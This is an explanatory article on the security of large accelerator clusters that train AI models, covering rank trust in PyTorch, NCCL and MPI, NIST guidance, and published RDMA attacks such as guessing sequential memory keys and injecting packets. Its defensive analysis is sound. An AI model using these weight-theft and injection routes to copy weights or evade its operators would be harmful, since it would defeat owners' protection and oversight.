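# Security and trust in large accelerator clusters that train AI models

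## How a training cluster is built and who might attack it

A training cluster is a set of servers that work together over a fast network to train one neural network. Each server has several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Large language models need thousands of these chips for weeks or months, because a single chip is too slow to finish the work and has too little memory to hold the model. The design comes from high-performance computing (HPC), the field that builds supercomputers for scientific simulation. Training clusters also inherited HPC's practice of trust between the processes of a parallel job, which generally accept what their peers send them without checking who sent it.

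Training clusters are becoming more tempting to attack. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single facility can easily cost more than a billion dollars. The model it produces is a file of numbers, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

### What happens in one training step

A neural network consists of layers of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training improves the weights by repeating one cycle. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the layers, predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which describes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased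 slightly. Different accelerators process different text and so compute different gradients, which they exchange and combine so that all have the same result. The optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradient, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the accelerators process the next batch with the updated weights.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta planned 1.2 million training steps for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and used 16 million tokens per step in the later part of the run. The training cycle does not go back to repair earlier steps, so once the optimizer has applied a wrong gradient, every later step starts from the altered weights, though later steps may dilute the error.

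A collective operation is an exchange in which every member of a group takes part. The best known is the all-reduce, which combines one array from each member and gives all of them the result. Bonato and colleagues analyzed traces of an 8-billion-parameter model in training and found 202 collective operations per GPU in a single step, largely because the layers exchange their gradients and updated weights one after another. A security check on each exchange would have to run just as often on every accelerator.

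### Which rank holds which part of the model

A node is one server in the cluster. It usually runs one process per accelerator. Each process has a number called its rank, and "rank" can also mean the process itself. Developers divide a model and its training data among the ranks in several ways, and they usually combine these methods. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe the methods by how each one partitions computation and memory.

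Under data parallelism, every worker has a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and the workers combine their gradients at the end of each step. Fully sharded data parallelism also divides the batch, but it spreads the weights, gradients and optimizer state across the workers, which gather missing weights from one another when they need them. Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages of a few consecutive layers, and small portions of the batch pass from stage to stage. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves, so each accelerator holds a slice of every weight matrix and the group must repeatedly combine its partial results. According to *H2* (2025), a paper on training across mixed types of chips, a Transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, needs two all-reduces to combine these results in the forward pass alone.

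The way a model is split across accelerators greatly affects how much a thief could steal from one of them. An accelerator in a pipeline or a tensor-parallel group never needs more than its own part of the model. If a developer relies on full sharding alone, each accelerator stores only a small part, but every layer passes through its memory during each training step, so an intruder who can wait a few seconds would see the whole model.

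An example job uses 16,384 accelerators, in 2,048 nodes of eight, to train a model with one trillion parameters, which take up 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each. Meta used up to the same number of GPUs, also eight to a server, to train its 405-billion-parameter model. In Meta's main configuration, one copy of the model spanned 128 GPUs. The example's model is about two and a half times as large, and each copy spans 512 accelerators, with tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators of a node and a pipeline of 64 nodes. The job therefore runs 32 copies, which work on different data.

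| Part of the job | How many there are | Weights it holds |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 16,384 | 1/512 of the model, about 3.9 GB |
| One node (one pipeline stage) | 2,048 | 1/64 of the model, about 31 GB |
| One copy of the model (64 nodes) | 32 | the whole model, 2 TB |

As Meta does, the example shards the optimizer state and gradients across the copies of the model. Each rank keeps its 3.9 GB of working weights in memory while it computes.

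### Why every rank waits for the slowest

How fast two ranks can exchange data depends on where they are in the cluster. According to Bonato and colleagues, links inside a node, such as Nvidia's NVLink, carry more than 600 gigabytes a second with delays of a few hundred nanoseconds. The network between nodes carries 25 to 200 gigabytes a second per link, with delays of microseconds. In newer hardware, the fast links cover a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an Nvidia rack in which nine switches connect 72 accelerators.

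The fabric is the high-speed network that connects the racks, together with its switches and management software. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had 16 GPUs to a rack, 192 racks to a pod and eight pods to a building; the example job would fill more than five such pods. Clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs often do not fit in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack nearby as to travel within a rack, 15 times as long to reach another section of the building and 30 times as long to reach another building.

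Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links and run data parallelism, which tolerates delay, over the longest ones. The cables between buildings would then carry mostly gradients and, under full sharding, weights. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that attackers could intercept traffic between data centers.

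Even with faster links, an all-reduce cannot finish until every participant has contributed. Lin and colleagues describe how one slow accelerator in a tensor-parallel group delays its pipeline stage, which delays its copy of the model, which delays all the other copies when they combine gradients. They took 3,079 jobs that ByteDance ran between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast each would have gone if all workers had kept pace. Slow workers had made 42.5 percent of the jobs at least 10 percent slower, and in the worst cases wasted 45 percent of a job's resources. Many of the delays came from uneven division of the work and from pauses while a process cleaned up its memory. Broken machines were not a significant cause. No attacker was involved, but sabotage that slowed one worker slightly might well be mistaken for uneven division of the work.

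A rank that stops can force the entire job to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention; automation handled the rest and kept the job doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time. Because crashes are so common and recovery is mostly automated, an intruder could cause one deliberately without attracting much attention.

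### The four zones

The nodes that do the training depend on other systems to let users log in and start jobs, assign nodes to those jobs, and supply the data. NIST divides these functions into four zones. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) described the zones for supercomputers, and Guo and Tomlinson have since adapted them to AI data centers.

The access zone is the part of the cluster connected directly to outside networks. Users and administrators connect through its login nodes, and data moves in and out through its transfer nodes. An AI data center that also serves finished models has a gateway here for customers' requests, which exposes the zone to more unknown users than a supercomputer usually has.

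The management zone contains the servers that run everything else. The scheduler decides which job gets which nodes and starts its processes there. Other servers install the operating system and settings on each node, keep the list of who may log in, translate names into network addresses and collect logs. Ordinary users cannot access these servers directly. Each node has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard through which administrators can switch the node off or replace its firmware, the software that runs below the operating system. The BMCs connect to the management zone over their own network.

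The computing zone contains the nodes, their accelerators and the fabric that connects them. In the example, it includes all 2,048 nodes. The data storage zone holds the training data and checkpoints. For Llama 3, Meta used 7,500 storage servers with a sustained throughput of 2 TB a second, enough to write the example's weights in about one second.

A single compute node connects to several of these zones. Petrie and Aarne describe three networks in a modern installation: a backend network for traffic between accelerators, a frontend network for storage and the internet, and a management network for the BMCs. An intruder on a node may therefore be able to leave the computing zone through connections unrelated to training.

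### Assets, goals and starting positions

A threat model sets down what an owner wants to protect, who might attack it and where the attack could begin. Mogilevsky, Lee and Yurcik (2005), in *Defining a Comprehensive Threat Model for High Performance Computational Clusters*, wrote an early one for clusters in general. The assets they list include users' data, the scheduler, the internal network and computing time, which intruders of that period wanted for cracking passwords. They note that an owner cannot protect these assets by removing them, because legitimate users want them too.

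A training run has five main assets. The weights are the product. The training code contains the developer's methods and is much easier to steal than the weights because it is far smaller. The data may be expensive, private or both. The correctness of the result can't be copied, but it is also an asset because a model with a hidden flaw may be worse than no model. The last asset is machine time, and the example job uses 16,384 accelerator-hours every hour even when it makes no progress.

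Security engineers group the possible harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a training run, confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the weights, code and data. Theft breaks it. Integrity means that nobody without permission changes anything, so the final weights are the ones the chosen code and data should have produced. Sabotaging the result breaks integrity. Availability means that the machine does its owner's work when the owner wants it, and interrupting or slowing the run breaks it. Mogilevsky and colleagues concede that one attack can fall under more than one heading. For example, corrupting the weights so crudely that the run has to restart breaks both integrity and availability.

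The three harms differ in how soon anyone notices. Operators notice a halted run at once, but a theft can leave the run undisturbed. Sabotage may be the hardest to detect. Meta suspected silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without raising an error, as the cause of six of its 419 unplanned interruptions, and that count includes only the cases someone noticed. Petrie and Aarne imagine a hostile state planting small, unpredictable errors in accelerators to hold back a rival's work, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

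An attacker's starting point matters as much as his goal. An outsider with stolen credentials enters through the access zone and at first has the rights of the person he impersonates. Guo and colleagues call multi-factor login a proven way to reduce this risk, but it helps less once someone has hijacked an open session.

A co-tenant is another customer or team with legitimate jobs on the same machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that programs can break out of their containers, and that accelerators can still hold remnants of one tenant's data when the next tenant uses them. These risks depend on how finely the operator shares the hardware. In ByteDance's training cluster, each job had its GPUs to itself and large jobs never shared a server, which would leave a co-tenant mainly the network, the storage and the scheduler to attack.

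Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who already have access. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. A supplier can compromise a cluster before it is switched on, through a chip, a piece of firmware or a software package. In December 2022, attackers used a malicious package called torchtriton to target PyTorch, the framework in which many developers write their training programs.

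Malicious code running inside the job is a separate threat, even though a supplier or an insider often helps it get there. The scheduler starts it with the same rights as the rest of the training program. Since all ranks normally load the same software, a malicious package could be active in 16,384 processes within minutes of launch. Defenses that assume one bad node among 2,048 good ones would be of little use against it.

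### The reach of a compromise

Petrie and Aarne think that one compromised device could be enough to leak valuable weights. Two decades ago, Mogilevsky and colleagues concluded that an intruder who had broken into one node of a cluster met very few limits inside. Neither claim holds for every cluster, and testing them on a given cluster means asking what an attacker who controls one component can read, alter or stop.

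A single node in the example job can stop the whole run by failing to respond. It controls at least its own contribution to the gradients, and what else it can alter depends on what its peers accept from it. It can also read about 31 GB of weights from its accelerators' memory, but that is only one sixty-fourth of the model and of limited use to a thief.

The same node also connects to the storage that holds the checkpoints. Guo and colleagues point out that most HPC file systems leave access control to the operating system of the node that mounts them, so a rogue machine that mounts one has complete control of its data. They add that, depending on configuration, an administrator on one compute node may have the same rights on every system in the HPC zones. An attacker who captures one node may therefore get one sixty-fourth of the model or all 2 TB of it, depending on access settings unrelated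 to how the model is split.

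## Why processes in a parallel job trust one another

By default, the other ranks of a job accept almost anything a compromised node sends them. The system checks a user's identity at login, and every later step, including the exchange of gradients, relies on that one check.

### From login to the first message

A user connects to a login node and proves who he is, ideally with a second factor such as a code from his phone. He then asks the scheduler to run a program on a number of nodes. The scheduler starts the processes under his account, so each has his rights. In the example job, one login leads to 16,384 processes.

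Each process then needs its own rank and a way to reach the others. Scientific programs usually rely on the Message Passing Interface (MPI) for this, the standard they have used to exchange data since the 1990s. Software that implements MPI includes a launcher, which starts the processes, and a manager, which keeps track of them. Each process opens a port, a numbered endpoint for network connections, and reports its address to the manager. To send data to another process, it looks up that process's address and connects.

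PyTorch programs usually exchange gradients through NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) calls NCCL the de facto standard for communication between GPUs. According to the *Setup* page of its documentation, NCCL has no launcher or process manager, so other software must first bring the ranks together.

In a typical PyTorch job, the launcher gives each process its rank, the total number of ranks and the address of the node that runs rank 0. Rank 0 opens a small shared table, the TCPStore, at that address, and the other ranks connect to it. Rank 0 then generates an NCCL "unique ID", which includes the address where it will wait for the other ranks, and writes the ID to the table. The others read the ID, connect to rank 0, send their own addresses and receive what they need to contact their neighbors. A single meeting point is slow for a very large job, so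 NVIDIA added a way to start up with several unique IDs.

The ranks can now open the connections that carry the training traffic. Between nodes, these generally use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. When a partial gradient arrives, the receiving rank adds it to its own, and the all-reduce does not check where the gradient came from.

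The start-up does include one small check. According to AMD's *Environment Variables*, AMD's counterpart to NCCL uses a 64-bit "magic" value in the handshake on certain internal connections, and the user can set it to the same number for every process in a job. This value can keep a rank from connecting to the wrong job by accident, but it is a poor password because anyone who can watch an unencrypted handshake can copy it.

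### The developers' own warnings

MPI frameworks "do not encrypt data or authenticate peer ranks", write Prout, Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024). Efforts to add such protection have found few users. According to Huawei's *Avoiding MPI All-Zero Listening*, MPI by default accepts connections on all of a machine's network addresses when several training processes start. HPC nodes often have several networks, as Open MPI's *TCP* page explains, so a rank that accepts connections on all of them may be reachable from networks the job never uses. Huawei advises customers to run MPI only in containers with an isolated network, so that other users of the machine cannot reach the "unauthenticated OpenMPI ports".

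According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the distributed features are for internal communication only. "For performance reasons", they have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They also "accept connections from anywhere" and run the work they receive without checking it. Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run their own code with the rights of the user who started the job. An intruder could send false gradients, read the weights in the process's memory, or open any file that user can open.

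PyTorch's distributed features let a peer run code remotely, which would be an emergency in a public web server. PyTorch's developers do not regard this as a vulnerability, and others have followed them. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* concerns a report of this behavior. The maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, rated the problem "unimportant" and left it unfixed. They called it a "non issue" because PyTorch documents the feature for internal use only, and they thought the report should probably be withdrawn. The developers of vLLM, a program that serves finished models to users, use the same PyTorch features for some traffic between nodes and repeat PyTorch's warning in their own documentation.

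NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default either, and NVIDIA makes the user responsible for providing a secure network. NVIDIA now offers optional encryption, which whoever builds the library has to enable. Every process in the job should load the same secret key before NCCL opens its first connection. The processes use this key to authenticate each other under TLS 1.3, the protocol that also secures web traffic, and to derive fresh keys for each connection. If the key is invalid or the encryption software is missing, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing without encryption.

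The option covers only the ordinary network connections that NCCL opens itself. It does not cover RDMA, NVLink, shared memory or plugins with their own transport. In the example job, it would protect the start-up but leave the gradients and weights as exposed as before. Because all 16,384 ranks hold the same key, a valid handshake shows that a peer belongs to the job but not which rank it is. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to secure the launcher and distribute the key, so an attacker who controls the launcher would probably get the key too.

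### NIST's rules for internal connections

NIST's guidance for HPC largely accepts this arrangement. The guidance is an overlay, which adapts NIST's general catalogue of security requirements, or "controls", to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) published the draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, with contributors from several US national laboratories. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) came out in May 2026. Both versions tailor 60 controls, but the wording of any one control may differ between them.

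Control CA-9 covers connections inside a system. The draft treats the four zones of a cluster as one component. A user's job may set up connections between authorized processes on different nodes, and these count as "authorized internal connections" that stay within the computing zone. The approval covers all such connections, so two ranks of the example job may connect without separate approval.

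Controls IA-2(1) and IA-2(2) require both administrators and ordinary users to log in with multi-factor authentication. The draft then lets a logged-in user connect from node to node under the same identity without a second factor. The user needs one again only when changing identity or when local policy requires it at a zone boundary. An attacker who takes over an open session could therefore move between the user's nodes without the second factor.

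Re-authentication, under control IA-11, means proving one's identity again after a set time. The draft says operators often set that time "to infinity" because a fresh check would interrupt long-running jobs. A training run may therefore continue for months on its first login. The draft keeps normal re-authentication for administrators in the management zone and requires it for those who log in to storage servers. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions of Meta's Llama 3 run, so the software that restarts such a job must have standing permission to do so.

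The most direct statement is in SC-8, where Guo and colleagues write that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time". Instead, they suggest private, non-routable networks, whose addresses are unreachable from outside, and give MPI jobs as an example. In SC-8(1), on cryptographic protection, they keep the full requirement for external connections but again allow that internal encryption may not be feasible. They expect that better hardware and software could change this. A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic but doesn't protect it from an intruder who already controls a node or switch on the network.

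The draft has a limited scope. It starts from NIST's moderate baseline, the middle of three levels, but few owners of AI data centers would call the theft of a leading model a moderate loss. The draft also notes that a system with several tenants may need a separate overlay, and many AI data centers have several tenants.

### Five premises and a long training run

The argument for letting processes trust one another without checks is that checks would slow down every job, while a hostile message is unlikely. One user owns all the ranks, the network is closed to outsiders, and the same administrators look after all the nodes in the same way. If a hostile message arrives anyway, the user can rerun the job without losing much. This argument is reasonable for a physicist's overnight simulation, but each of its premises is weaker for a training run that lasts for months.

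**One user owns all the ranks.** In a narrow sense, this premise fits a large training run better than it fits most HPC jobs, because a single company may fill the whole machine with one job under one account. But that account runs code from many sources. For example, NCCL loads plugins that choose the method for each collective operation or provide the network transport, and major cloud companies supply their own plugins. Zheng points out that these plugins run unchecked inside the training process with all its rights, and that one of NCCL's own plugins has crashed production training jobs.

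Zheng built a system that inspects a plugin's code before NCCL uses it. It rejected all seven unsafe test programs and added 80 to 130 nanoseconds per decision. But it accepted a deliberately bad plugin that broke no memory rules and cut throughput by 87 to 95 percent. The system assumes that a trusted operator wrote the plugin, so it offers little protection against a malicious author.

The user may not own the machines, either. Guo and Tomlinson, in NIST's 2026 draft on AI data centers, describe a "trust dilemma" among the tenants who use the data center, the owners of the models and the operators of the hardware. Model owners want to protect their weights, tenants want to protect their data, and operators want to protect their machines from malicious tenant code. By contrast, the institution that runs a traditional research cluster seldom has much reason to steal a user's simulation.

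Processes in a parallel job trust one another partly on the premise that the network is closed. That premise has failed in ordinary HPC too. In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputing centers in several European countries, and Prout and colleagues report that centers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom went offline during the cleanup. AI data centers are more exposed because they take in outside data and many also serve customers. Some training runs now extend over several sites, which, according to Guo and Tomlinson, exposes internal networks to public infrastructure. They cite Microsoft, which connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train one model together.

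Closing every opening in a network protects it only from outsiders, and in the 2005 threat model an intruder already inside faces few limits. In the example job, the inside consists of 2,048 nodes, the switches between them and everyone with administrative access to either.

**The same administrators run every node in the same way.** This prevents many mistakes, because no node has a forgotten password or an outdated operating system. It also means that a flaw in one node is probably a flaw in all of them. Even after installing identical software on 2,048 nodes, administrators cannot easily confirm that the nodes are identical below the operating system, because firmware can survive a reinstallation. Guo and Tomlinson list such firmware in the BMC, the network cards, the GPUs and the storage controllers.

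**Results are easy to recompute.** AI training changes this assumption most clearly. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues advise against backing up everything on an HPC system, partly because intermediate results "often change and have little innate value". They add that a job can restart after a power cut without affecting its correctness. In training, the intermediate result is an unfinished model, and late in the run it may be worth nearly as much as the finished one.

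Checkpoints limit the work lost to a fault only when someone notices the fault soon. The example job uses 393,216 accelerator-hours a day, or about 35 million in 90 days. If an operator discovers sabotage 30 days after it began, they have to discard nearly 12 million accelerator-hours of work. Rerunning the job cannot undo a theft, and it repairs sabotage only if the operator can tell which checkpoint was the last good one.

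**Checks slow jobs down.** HPC operators worry about this because, as Prout and colleagues explain, a few extra milliseconds make no difference to someone loading a web page but can badly slow an MPI job if they delay a memory transfer. They also note that the patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws made public in 2018, reduced performance by 15 to 40 percent, and that some industries were unwilling to accept that loss. Small delays matter just as much in a training run, where every rank waits for the slowest.

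This is a good argument against checking every message, but a much weaker one against checking each connection once, when it opens. If identity checks added 30 seconds to each start of the example job, and the job restarted every three hours, as Meta's did on average, it would lose about 0.3 percent of its time. PyTorch's developers cite performance as the reason for omitting both encryption and authorization, but performance better explains the missing encryption.

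The length of the run also changes the comparison. Suppose a check slows a job by 1 percent and would stop an intrusion that ruins the whole run. The check saves machine time on average if the chance of such an intrusion during the run is above 1 percent. That threshold is equivalent to about one intrusion every 100 days for a one-day job, but only one every 25 years for a 90-day job. Counting the value of stolen weights would lower the threshold further. The calculation holds only if the check works, which defenders of the old model have good reason to doubt.

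### One job, one principal

The best argument for this trust holds even if the network is open and reruns are expensive. All ranks in a job act for one principal, the person or organization on whose behalf they run. They are parts of a single program that is too big for one chip. Two ranks in a tensor-parallel group, for example, each compute a piece of the same matrix multiplication. Like two functions in an ordinary program, they aren't expected to authenticate each other, because they serve the same interests and neither holds data that must be kept secret from the other.

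Identity checks between ranks would do little against the attacker who matters most, someone who has captured a rank. That attacker can use the rank's keys to pass the check and then send a false gradient over an authenticated connection. On this view, defenses belong at the boundary of the job, where they would do more good than checks between ranks.

The point about captured ranks is correct, and any proposal to authenticate every process has to answer it. But it only justifies trust among the members of a job, and the default software does not check who is a member. A PyTorch process that accepts connections from anywhere trusts every machine that can reach it, even one acting for a different principal. If the defense belongs at the boundary of the job, something has to control which machines can connect across that boundary.

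Ranks that share a principal can still have different needs. In the example job, a node in the third stage of the pipeline never needs the weights of the fortieth stage. The owner may also have good reason to trust his own intentions but not know whether each of his 2,048 nodes is working properly. If each rank had its own identity, an operator could limit what it may reach, trace a bad value to its source, or expel one rank without changing the keys of all the others.

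Guo and Tomlinson lean toward the skeptics in their 2026 draft, which was open for public comment until September 25. They recommend "zero trust", under which every user, device and workflow must continuously prove its identity, but they do not say how a training job could do this at full speed. They also acknowledge that there are no security standards specific to AI data centers yet.

### Checking the user instead of the process

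Prout and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory considered making the programs on its supercomputers more secure. They decided it was hopeless because nearly every HPC user writes code, few are professional programmers, and new students arrive every fall. The laboratory instead changed the system around the programs so that each user seems to have their own supercomputer.

The laboratory's main tool on the network is a user-based firewall, which allows or blocks a connection according to who owns the processes at its two ends. An ordinary firewall filters by address and port, which is of little use when users keep writing new programs. When a process tries to connect to another node, the receiving node holds the request and queries the sending node for the process's owner. It looks up the owner of the receiving process in the same way. The connection goes ahead if both processes belong to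 the same user, or if the sender belongs to a group that the receiver has chosen to admit. The firewall examines only new connections, so data on established ones passes without further checks.

Other settings support the firewall. The scheduler gives each node to one user at a time, and users can log in only to nodes running their jobs. A script clears GPU memory after each job. Users cannot see each other's processes, and this alone protected the laboratory from a flaw in the Slurm scheduler before it was made public. Prout and colleagues say that the measures also prevent accidents, such as two users picking the same port and corrupting each other's data.

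The firewall would stop other users of the cluster from connecting to the example job, which PyTorch does not do. It would not restrict connections among the job's 16,384 ranks, because they all belong to one account. It would also allow connections from that user's other jobs, including an experiment with a package he downloaded that morning. The sending node reports who owns the connection, so an attacker with administrator rights on that node could presumably report a false name.

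The available checks differ mainly in whom they still let in:

| What a peer must show | Where this applies | Who can still connect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PyTorch's distributed features; MPI by default | Anyone who can reach the port |
| A 64-bit "magic" value | Some start-up connections in NCCL and AMD's counterpart | Anyone who has seen the value |
| The right user account | The firewall at MIT Lincoln Laboratory | The user's other jobs; an attacker with administrator rights on a node |
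| A key shared by the whole job | NCCL's optional encryption | A captured rank, posing as any other |
| A key of its own | Per-process authentication | A captured rank, but only as itself |

The firewall also has a gap on the fast network, because it handles TCP and UDP, the two common internet protocols, but does not inspect RDMA traffic. It can usually control RDMA indirectly, since most programs set up their RDMA connections over TCP. But a program can instead use the connection manager built into InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers and AI clusters. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that these connections bypass the firewall.

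## What the high-speed network checks and what it does not

Once two ranks have opened an RDMA connection, data passes between them without going through their operating systems. Only the receiving network card checks whether a packet may change memory. It compares several numbers in the packet, all normally sent unencrypted, with numbers it has stored.

### One write, step by step

Suppose rank 5 of the example job needs to write part of its gradient into the memory of rank 517, which holds the same slice of another copy of the model. Rank 517 first registers a region of its memory with its network card. The card issues a 32-bit number called the remote key, or rkey, and records which addresses the key covers and whether peers may read or write there. The memory can belong to an accelerator, so the data doesn't have to pass through the node's main memory.

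Each rank also creates its end of the connection, called a queue pair, and its card gives that end a 24-bit connection number. The ranks then send each other their connection numbers, addresses and keys. Xing, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bedrock* that RDMA libraries exchange these without encryption, although an application can use its own secure protocol.

Rank 5's card now sends a packet with the data and these numbers. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes the order in which the receiving card checks it. The card verifies the checksums and looks for an open connection with that number and that sender's network address. It then compares the packet's sequence number with its own counter. Finally, it checks that this connection may use the memory the rkey belongs to. If every check passes, the card writes the data to the requested address.

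| Field | Length | What a match shows | Why it does not prove who sent the packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's network address | 16 bits on InfiniBand, 32 or more on Ethernet | The packet bears the address of the connected machine | An administrator of another machine may be able to take over the address |
| Connection number | 24 bits | The receiver has such a connection | Many cards have assigned these numbers in order |
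| Sequence number | 24 bits | The packet is the next one due | An attacker can try all 16.8 million values |
| Memory address | 64 bits | The data falls inside registered memory | Programs often place this memory predictably |
| Rkey | 32 bits | The sender knows the key for this memory | Anyone who sees or guesses the key can use it |
| Checksum | 32 bits | The packet suffered no accidental damage | The formula is public, so a forger can compute it |

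An RDMA packet contains the secret that authorizes access, called the rkey. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) notes that a valid rkey and an address are enough to read or write, without any higher-level authentication. The paper considers this suitable for trusted HPC clusters but risky in public clouds. With a cryptographic proof, the sender would instead combine a secret with the packet's contents to produce a short code, without sending the secret, so someone who saw one packet could not make another.

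The packet also lacks the sender's connection number. The designers left it out because each connection joins exactly two endpoints, so the receiver already stores the number. As a result, the card cannot distinguish between two connections from the same machine to the same endpoint.

Rank 517's program gets no notice of the write, and if a check fails, the card drops the packet without telling the program. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Tsai and Zhang, 2019) warns that this makes it hard to tell later who wrote a bad value or read a secret one.

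### Keys in sequence

An attacker who cannot watch the network has to guess numbers such as the keys to memory regions. Tsai and Zhang recorded the keys of the first 5,000 memory regions that a machine registered, using three generations of network cards from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA. All three generations produced obvious patterns, and the first 500 keys rose in sequence. Tsai and Zhang did not build an attack that exploits these patterns.

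The pattern makes a key much faster to guess. A random 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values. A wrong guess can break the attacker's connection, so this estimate assumes that he reconnects each time, which takes about 7 milliseconds in the setup that Xing and colleagues measured. Trying every value would then take 350 days. If he knows where the sequence starts and that the target is among the first 500 regions, he has only 500 candidates and needs 3.5 seconds. The 32-bit key then protects the memory about as well as a random 9-bit key would. Parallel connections would shorten both times. He still needs a valid address, but Tsai and Zhang note that most RDMA storage systems register a few large regions, so one correct key gives access to a lot of memory.

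Two years later, *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated working attacks. It considered four kinds of attacker: an ordinary user on another machine, an administrator on another machine who can fabricate packets, someone who controls the network, and someone who has planted malware on a machine that uses RDMA.

Taranov and Rothenberger list the study's ten weaknesses alongside its source code. Six make numbers easier for an attacker to guess. Memory keys are not random enough, their generator starts from a fixed state, and connections share that generator. Memory regions are placed one after another in the address space, connection numbers rise steadily, and sequence numbers start from a fixed value. Two more are the lack of encryption and authentication and the victim's limited means of detecting an attack. The last two increase the damage an attack can do. Programs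 often put all their connections into one protection domain, a group with the same access rights, and a feature called implicit on-demand paging can make a process's whole address space accessible at once.

The six attacks cover all three kinds of harm. Three let an attacker inject packets under a false identity, access memory without permission, and use RDMA to help other malware, for example by reading a machine's memory remotely without leaving a trace. The other three deny service by forcing a connection into an error state, using up the card's supply of connections, and overloading the card with requests.

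In the measurements that Xing and colleagues summarize, each new key on the Broadcom cards was 256 higher than the last. An attacker could try every sequence number in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards. An attacker with one or two machines could cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten.

### Injection without administrator rights

The injection tool in *ReDMArk* needed administrator rights. *NeVerMore*, from the same group at ETH Zurich, showed that an ordinary user could inject packets into any connection on a network card shared with the victim. The user creates a second connection aimed at the victim's remote endpoint, which none of the tested cards refused. Because packets don't carry the sender's connection number, the remote card could not distinguish the user's packets from the victim's.

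Taranov and colleagues tested 31 cards, covering three Mellanox models and two Broadcom models. Every card assigned connection numbers in order, starting near a small fixed value after each restart. On one of the newer cards, trying all the sequence numbers took 1.6 seconds. The attack worked on InfiniBand and Ethernet, and even through IPsec, a standard method of encrypting internet traffic. IPsec protected the path between two machines, but every user on a machine shared that protection. The group also used the attack to access network disks directly, bypassing the operating system's and file system's permissions. In a training cluster, such disks might hold checkpoints.

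The threat to the example job is narrower, because the job has its nodes to itself. The local user would have to be a compromised service or a malicious package running under another account. A captured rank already has the keys to its neighbors' communication buffers, because the neighbors supplied them. Predictable keys might also let it reach other memory registered on the same card. How much that exposes depends on the program. If a developer registers the weights themselves to avoid copying them, a correct guess could expose all 3.9 GB of weights on an accelerator.

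### Which weaknesses remain

These measurements are at least four years old. Card makers can improve a key generator or refuse duplicate connections through new firmware or drivers, and programmers can create more protection domains. Adding the sender's connection number to each packet would be much harder because it would require changing the InfiniBand standard, which RDMA over Ethernet also follows.

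Recent work still describes the basic protocol the same way. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) says that RDMA lacks built-in encryption. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) calls the key and sequence checks insufficient, though it relies on the earlier studies for this. However, *The Computer System Trail* (2026) reports that many RDMA cards now include hardware encryption, such as Google's PSP protocol.

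An operator therefore can't tell from the old measurements whether his own cards issue predictable keys, so he would have to test them. Random keys would stop an attacker who guesses keys but not one who can read the traffic. The 2025 storage paper suggests using short-lived keys for small regions and a separate protection domain for each tenant to limit the damage from a leaked key.

### Source checks in the switch

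*Bedrock*, by Xing and colleagues, adds the missing source check to the network. A switch can detect which port a packet arrived through, and the sender cannot fake this. The switch keeps a table of the network address that belongs to each port and drops any packet whose source address doesn't match. An attacker who uses his own address gets past the switch, but the receiving card then rejects the packet because the address doesn't match the connection.

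The port cannot distinguish an attacker from a victim on the same machine. *Bedrock* therefore adds a small program to the operating system's kernel that records which process created each connection. Each packet then carries the sender's connection number instead of the receiver's, and the switch uses it to look up the only endpoint that the sender may reach. The switch can also restrict each connection to certain memory addresses, and it can log requests, which gives investigators a record that RDMA otherwise lacks.

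The prototype detected or blocked every attack that Xing and colleagues launched, or logged it for later investigation. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. On a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2 percent longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0 percent. With request sizes from real workloads, requests took 2.94 percent longer and throughput fell by 0.09 percent. Throughput matters more for training, which moves gigabytes at a time, but the benchmark used requests of at most 4,096 bytes over 25-gigabit cards, so the results may not hold for gradient exchange at many times that speed.

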